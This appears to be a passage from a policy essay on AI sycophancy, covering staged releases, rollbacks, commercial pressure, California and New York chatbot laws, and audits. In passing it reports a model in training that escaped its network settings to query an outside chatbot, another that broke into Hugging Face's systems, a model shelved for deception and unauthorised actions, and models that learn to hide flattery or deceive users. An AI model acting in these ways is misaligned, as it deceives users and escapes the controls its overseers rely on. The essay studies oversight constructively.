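The company shouldn't always take these responses in order. Removing a reward signal affects only the next model, so a rollback shouldn't wait for it. When there is evidence of serious harm, the company should roll back without trying the patch first.

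Nobody responsible for growth has authority at any stage, because they are judged partly by usage, which a sycophantic model can increase. For instance, the goals of OpenAI's internal "Code Orange" in October 2025 included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Product managers can still argue for a launch, but they shouldn't decide whether it goes ahead.

### How many people a 1% stage exposes

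At the time of the April update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Releasing a model to 1% of them would expose about 5 million people. If 2% of those people were especially susceptible to harmful validation, as in the earlier monitoring example, the release would reach about 100,000 susceptible users.

The company could test for sycophancy on far fewer people. Detecting the harm in that monitoring example took about 11,100 conversations with each version. Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality are rarer, at about one in 1,300 with Claude. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 31,000 conversations per version, assuming the judge made no mistakes. A test on 0.01% of users, or 50,000 people, would be large enough for either purpose and would expose about 1,000 susceptible people instead of 100,000.

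A company may have other reasons for a 1% stage, such as testing server load or looking for even rarer failures. But it should start with the smallest group that provides enough data to answer its question, and move to 1% only if the results are good.

### How each stage can fail

Internal testing can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, says that the company hadn't run the right tests, but he also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown. That probably depends on the test. OpenAI said the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so a set of factual questions might not have revealed much. Memory makes testing even harder. Lambert notes that a company would have to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost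 impossible.

People who volunteer to test a chatbot may not resemble other users. They may be better than most at spotting flattery, or fonder of the product and less likely to complain. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also warns that an alpha phase is effectively a release, so a company shouldn't use it to try out a model it wouldn't otherwise consider safe.

Managers would repeat OpenAI's mistake if they let high approval outweigh the other measures at the 1% stage. The stage is also too short to detect a belief or dependence that develops over months. A longer stage would help, but it would expose more people to a bad model for longer.

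After full release, staff may not recognise a warning. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received a burst of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress. A team that reads only complaints would miss warnings like these, which came from delighted users.

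A prompt patch may hide sycophancy without removing it. The Decoder cites former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as saying that fine-tuning builds sycophancy into a model's weights, so changing the instructions can't simply switch it off. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adler's warning that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. Complaints may fall after a patch because the model has stopped using extravagant praise, even if it still agrees with false claims. The team therefore needs to repeat the full sycophancy test with the new prompt.

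Removing a reward signal fails if the company removes the wrong one, or if other signals also reward agreement. It can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a reward gap of zero leaves agreement at the base model's level. Retraining a sycophantic model with a neutral reward would therefore keep it sycophantic, so the company should start again from a version that predates the problem.

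A rollback also depends on having a good earlier version. OpenAI restored an earlier version called GG, despite its sycophancy, because the alternatives were worse at other tasks. GPT-4o remained available until the company retired it in February 2026. Before each launch, a company can prepare by running its current sycophancy tests on several older versions and choosing which one it will restore if the launch goes wrong. It should also decide in advance how much coding or mathematical ability it would give up for less sycophancy, because that will be harder to decide while users are complaining.

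## Whether staged procedures can be enforced

A company could adopt every trigger and time limit in the tables above and still ignore them when a popular model fails. A staged procedure is enforceable only if its triggers can be measured, someone sees the measurements, someone has the power to stop the product, and the company loses more by ignoring a trigger than by obeying it. OpenAI now comes close to meeting these conditions for some dangers, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment. Procedures for sycophancy are harder to enforce because a company that ignores a trigger may gain users.

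### The pressure to keep users

People who detect a problem may lack the power to act on it. In late 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and insufficiently rigorous. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared. The colleagues' doubts were reasonable, but they could delay the idea because OpenAI apparently had no rule for how much evidence a simple precaution needs.

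Users can also reverse a decision to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman let paying customers keep the old model. Platformer reports that, in one week, OpenAI reversed many of its launch decisions and began to acknowledge publicly that some people had become strongly attached to its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would decide when to retire GPT-4o by watching how many people used it. The decision would therefore depend on usage rather than on the model's behaviour.

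OpenAI may have had good reasons for the reversal besides revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed a psychologist who said that some users would lose a support system they relied on. A company that withdraws a model overnight can hurt the people it is trying to protect, so a rollback plan for an older model should include notice and help with the change.

Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's executives explained the "Code Orange" of October 2025 by saying that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Around the same time, the company announced that it would relax some restrictions and let its chatbots have more "personality". This does not show that OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and in the same month the company reported far fewer undesired replies about delusions and emotional reliance. But a written trigger matters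 most when executives see a safer chatbot as a commercial problem, as OpenAI's evidently did.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite thousands of messages from its admirers. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. The retirement shows that OpenAI can withdraw a model some users love, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do about a sycophantic model that most of its customers were using.

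### Rules that stop other dangers

OpenAI does block models for other reasons. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of deception and unauthorised actions. A month earlier, it had paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These decisions delayed products in a competitive market, so commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns.

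OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company controls models from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the rules in detail. A model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before its public release. During research, a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

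One incident shows these rules working. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The trigger was clear, somebody saw it, and somebody had the power to act. Ignoring it would also have been damaging, because in July another model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

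The rules that 日本時事新聞 describes contain nothing comparable for sycophancy. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy the model, and misalignment, which means behaviour the developers did not intend. Sycophancy could count as misalignment, but the rules set no threshold for how much of it would stop a release. Someone would also have to decide what rate of sycophancy is too high, whereas whether a model has reached the internet is a yes-or-no question.

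OpenAI's other commitments leave a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Belief spirals harm people one at a time, so even if a sycophantic assistant contributed to hundreds of deaths, no single incident would meet that threshold.

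The power to stop a release also rests with people who have to think about growth. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and the Astra decision is consistent with that. But this is a company's promise about its own conduct, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever stopped a model for being too agreeable.

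### Letters, laws and lawsuits

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law in the United States, began with letters. Georgetown Law (2025) mentions a letter from 44 attorneys general pressing AI executives about harm to children, and later letters to OpenAI's board from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which they called dark patterns, a term for designs that impair a user's free choice. They asked the companies to test for these outputs before release, train the people who rate answers, and recall any product whose dangerous outputs they can't stop. A letter imposes no duty, but a company that has received one will find it harder to argue in court that it didn't know about the risk.

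That letter appears in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that has since become law. The analysis also summarises SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law (2025). SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours.

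The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* groups SB 243 with New York's S-3008C, an earlier law on AI companions that also focuses on disclosure and crisis plans. Neither law regulates how agreeable an assistant may be. In July 2025, SB 243 still required regular independent audits with a public summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law did not.

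Many states followed, with twelve enacting companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some bills came close to naming sycophancy, such as one from the Washington State Legislature that listed "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" among manipulative techniques. Later in the year, California and New York passed laws that address flattery or sycophancy by name. The table shows the June 2026 version of California's SB 1119.

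| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on agreement | Measures to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children | No flattery of users under 18 |
| Other duties | Risk assessment, safety policy, parental controls, annual independent audit | No claims to be a real person with emotions, no encouragement of secrecy, and other bans |
| Who can go to court | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | The attorney general |
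| Possible consequences | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; court orders; damages | Damages, shutdown of the chatbot, destruction of data |
| Start | Most duties by July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The enacted version of SB 1119 kept the audits and both routes to court, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

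New York's law has the stronger remedy. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a violation could lead to the chatbot being shut down. Someone outside the company could therefore stop the product, though only after a lawsuit. The law could also affect adults. Brinsa (2026) argues in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that it can cover general-purpose assistants and that companies will have to treat every user as a child until they establish otherwise.

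Both laws aim to protect children, but many of the people in reported belief spirals were adults. Neither law limits how much weight a company may give to users' approval in training or release decisions. An earlier text from the New York State Senate would have barred outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of safety guardrails, but it would not have regulated rewards.

Federal law adds little so far. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and profit from engagement, but such an inquiry only gathers information. A Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, introduced in October 2025, had not reached the floor when the ABA Journal wrote about it. The White House has proposed a national policy that would override state laws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic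 AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*. If Congress adopted it, the rules in California and New York might no longer apply.

Families and states can sue under existing law. The Assembly committee lists cases in which families allege that ChatGPT or Character.AI contributed to a young person's death. The allegations are unproven, but companies have changed their products in response. Character.AI barred users under 18 after several suits, and OpenAI announced parental controls after Raine's family sued. In October 2026, Levy reports, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Such a suit could help enforcement even without a verdict, because a court can order a company to hand over internal test results and messages that no statute makes public.

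### Duties that outsiders can check

An inspector needs only an ordinary account to check most notices. To test the break reminder in SB 243, they could register as a minor, keep a conversation going for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. A regulator could automate this test and run it weekly. But the duties that are easiest to check may protect users the least. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner telling people the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on them.

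A ban on flattery is harder to check because an inspector who sends test messages still has to decide which replies break the rule. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst whom Levy interviewed, says that several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company could reasonably argue that telling a nervous 15-year-old that their essay has a good opening is encouragement rather than flattery.

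The June version of California's SB 1119 defines a reply as sycophantic if it validates a user's preferences or desires with "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The sycophancy is excessive if it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Unlike the definition researchers use, this one doesn't depend on whether the validation was justified. It would also be difficult to prove from outside the company. Evidence of a reply's purpose, if there is any, would be in internal documents, and measuring its effect on engagement would probably take an A/B test. A prosecutor with only the transcript could show that the assistant validated a child's plan, but not that this kept children coming back.

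Training rewards are not visible from outside a company, so an inspector who wants to know what the company rewards has to examine the reward itself. Two assistants may give similar answers on a public test even though only one learned from users' ratings, and such tests did not detect even the deception that Williams and colleagues' booking model had learned.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that outsiders would need to ask, including whether the company has run A/B tests of sycophantic behaviour and measured the effect on growth, who approved the latest model, and whether any executive's pay depends on how many messages users send each day. A company could answer most of these questions quickly from ordinary business records, but at present it usually has no obligation to do so.

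### The case for recalls, named executives and audits

In November 2025, Georgetown Law followed these questions with a list of proposals from three former senior officials at US consumer-protection agencies. They doubt that companies will adopt the measures voluntarily, because doing so may conflict with how the companies make money. Four of the proposals directly concern whether a staged procedure can bind a company.

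A company that can't stop dangerous sycophancy would have to withdraw the product, following recall procedures that other industries already use. A hosted chatbot is unusually easy to recall. Carmakers have to persuade owners to bring in their cars, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The main obstacle is getting a company to decide on a recall, and a legal duty would leave less of that decision to the company. The duty would also protect a careful company from losing users to a rival that keeps its agreeable model online.

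**Named executives.** Companies would put one executive in charge of sycophancy and record who authorised each release. In a large company, one team designs the reward, another runs the A/B test and a third talks to the model, so each can assume that another will object. An executive who has to sign the release has a reason to check with all three. Georgetown Law also proposes changing how companies set pay, so that nobody earns a bonus for retaining users through flattery.

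Independent auditors would examine the models and, among other things, look for training data that rewards agreement. They could do much of this without reading anyone's conversations. For instance, they could measure the reward gap by having the company's reward model score 1,000 pairs of agreeing and correcting answers. To prevent the company from showing auditors a reward model that is less biased toward agreement than the one it uses, the company could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the reward model before training, and the auditors would later check that the model they were given matches it.

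Companies would keep public logs of each incident and what they did about it, with deadlines such as responding to high-risk outputs within 24 hours. With dates for both the warning and the response, outsiders could see whether a trigger had led to action. With a public log, someone might also have connected the odd emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 with similar reports elsewhere.

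Some of this has begun voluntarily. In September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", an idea he credited to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, under procedures that cover disputes and publication. This is probably the closest any outsider has come to the access needed to audit training rewards. But the evaluators may focus on more dramatic risks than flattery, and they are there at OpenAI's invitation. Amodei wants the law to include both audits and embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

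In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This documentation could easily list every reward, its weight and its measured effect on agreement. OpenAI's early guidelines focus on technical safeguards, operations and misalignment incidents, and the company describes full safety cases, with evidence to the standard of aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

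### Why enforcement may still fail

The most basic difficulty is that experts don't agree on what to count. Suppose a regulator decides that an assistant may endorse no more than 5% of users' false beliefs. Sampling error would be manageable. An auditor who tested 1,000 fresh questions could be reasonably sure of a breach if the assistant endorsed the false belief in more than about 6.1% of them, and would catch a model whose true rate was 8% about 98% of the time. But if the auditor relied on the imperfect judge model from the earlier example of release testing, a model exactly at the limit would appear to be at 9.25%, and the company would have good reason to contest the judge. A workable rule therefore has to specify the limit, how to grade the answers, and how to correct for grading errors.

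Because of this, regulators should probably begin with rules about procedure. They can get clear answers about whether a company ran its sycophancy test, recorded the result before the launch and stopped when the result crossed its own threshold. But the company chooses the threshold and may set it so high that no result ever crosses it. Making companies publish their thresholds would at least expose the laxest ones.

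A company can also game a fixed test by training on its public questions. To prevent this, auditors can write new questions for each audit and release them afterwards. Inspections of training data are harder to safeguard, because a company may pass one without knowing that its data makes the model more sycophantic. The data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic looked neutral, so an audit has to cover the trained model too.

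Annual audits are slow as well. Under the June version of SB 1119, California's attorney general has until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and audits begin 180 days after the rules are adopted, so the first might not take place until mid-2028. An auditor who tests the model running at the time could easily miss one like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which lasted only a few days. The auditor would learn more from records of every release.

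The secrecy of the audits also limits their effect. Under SB 1119, the reports go to the attorney general in confidence, and the public gets an annual summary from 2028. There are decent reasons for this, since a full report might reveal trade secrets or help people get around safeguards. But users could not compare companies, and a company with a poor report would lose no customers over it.

Fines can impose a cost instead, but only if somebody proves the violation. If a company negligently exposed 100,000 Californian children to a sycophantic update, the maximum penalty in the June version would be $500 million. If prosecutors had a 2% chance of detecting and proving the violation, the expected fine would be $10 million, and a large company might earn more than that from the extra use. Raising that chance to 20% would deter the company as much as a tenfold increase in the fine. Access to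 records may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

Companies may also object on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts often accept rules that require companies to state a plain fact, such as that a chatbot is not human. A ban on flattery is easier to challenge because it regulates what the assistant may say, and a duty to publish a sycophancy score could force a company to endorse a disputed judgement of its own product. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is also disputed. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as speech. Confidential audits are harder to challenge on these grounds because the company doesn't have to say anything in public.

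Opponents also object to the cost. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) set out a coalition of trade associations' opposition to the bill unless it was amended. According to the Assembly committee, the coalition was concerned that the compliance duties were overly prescriptive and burdensome. Another group argued that startups would bear disproportionate costs. That objection seems fair for a company with a few thousand users. A law could address it by requiring full audits only for products with millions of users, where even a small rate of harm affects many people.

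### Models that nobody can recall

Recalls and audits depend on a company that controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, and the developer can't replace that copy or change its instructions. Retraining can also remove safeguards built into the weights, as Williams and colleagues showed with a safety-trained Llama model.

The law can still apply to companies that offer such a model to others. SB 1119 covers whoever makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, so an app built on a downloaded model would fall under the same rules as ChatGPT. The rules probably wouldn't cover someone who runs the model on their own computer. Most people use hosted apps, so rules for operators could protect most users.

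Demand for agreeable models will not disappear either. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before GPT-4o was retired, some of its admirers used the API access that OpenAI still offered to train their own versions on the original. They had chosen the model knowing that OpenAI wanted to withdraw it, and there is a good case for leaving adults free to do that. Private copies don't normally send ratings back to a developer, so they can't feed the loops that run through training and release decisions. They can still contribute to a belief spiral, and nobody else will be monitoring the conversation.

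For hosted assistants, whether someone can verify a stage depends mostly on what the company lets them see. The table shows what outsiders could check on their own at each stage and what access an auditor (an embedded evaluator, a government inspector or an independent firm) would need to check the rest.

| Stage | What anyone can check | What an auditor could verify | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
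| Training reward | Nothing directly | Which signals the company rewards, their weights and the reward gap | Training records; the ability to query the reward model |
| Internal test | Published scores, but not how the company chose them | Lean and discrimination on fresh questions; whether hands-on testers objected | The candidate model with the app's full settings; testers' original reports |
| Opt-in group | Volunteers' own accounts | Whether the flag rate crossed its threshold | Results for both versions; a sample of graded conversations, with consent |
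| Test on 1% of users | Almost nothing | Flag rate, accuracy and approval; who allowed the rollout to continue | Complete A/B results; the dated record of the decision |
| Full release | Replies to test accounts; public complaints | Flag rate by topic over time | Analyses of live conversations that conceal users' identities; the incident log |
| Intervention in a conversation | Whether notices and reminders appear | How often triggers fire, and whether anyone responds | Trigger logs; records of human reviews |
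| Prompt patch | Whether replies to test accounts change | Whether lean falls as well as obvious praise | Both prompts and both model versions |
| Removal of a reward signal | Nothing directly | Whether the next model trained without it, and with what effect | Training records for both models |
| Rollback | A visible change in behaviour; the company's announcement | Which version is running, and how long after the trigger it returned | Version records with times; test results for the restored model |
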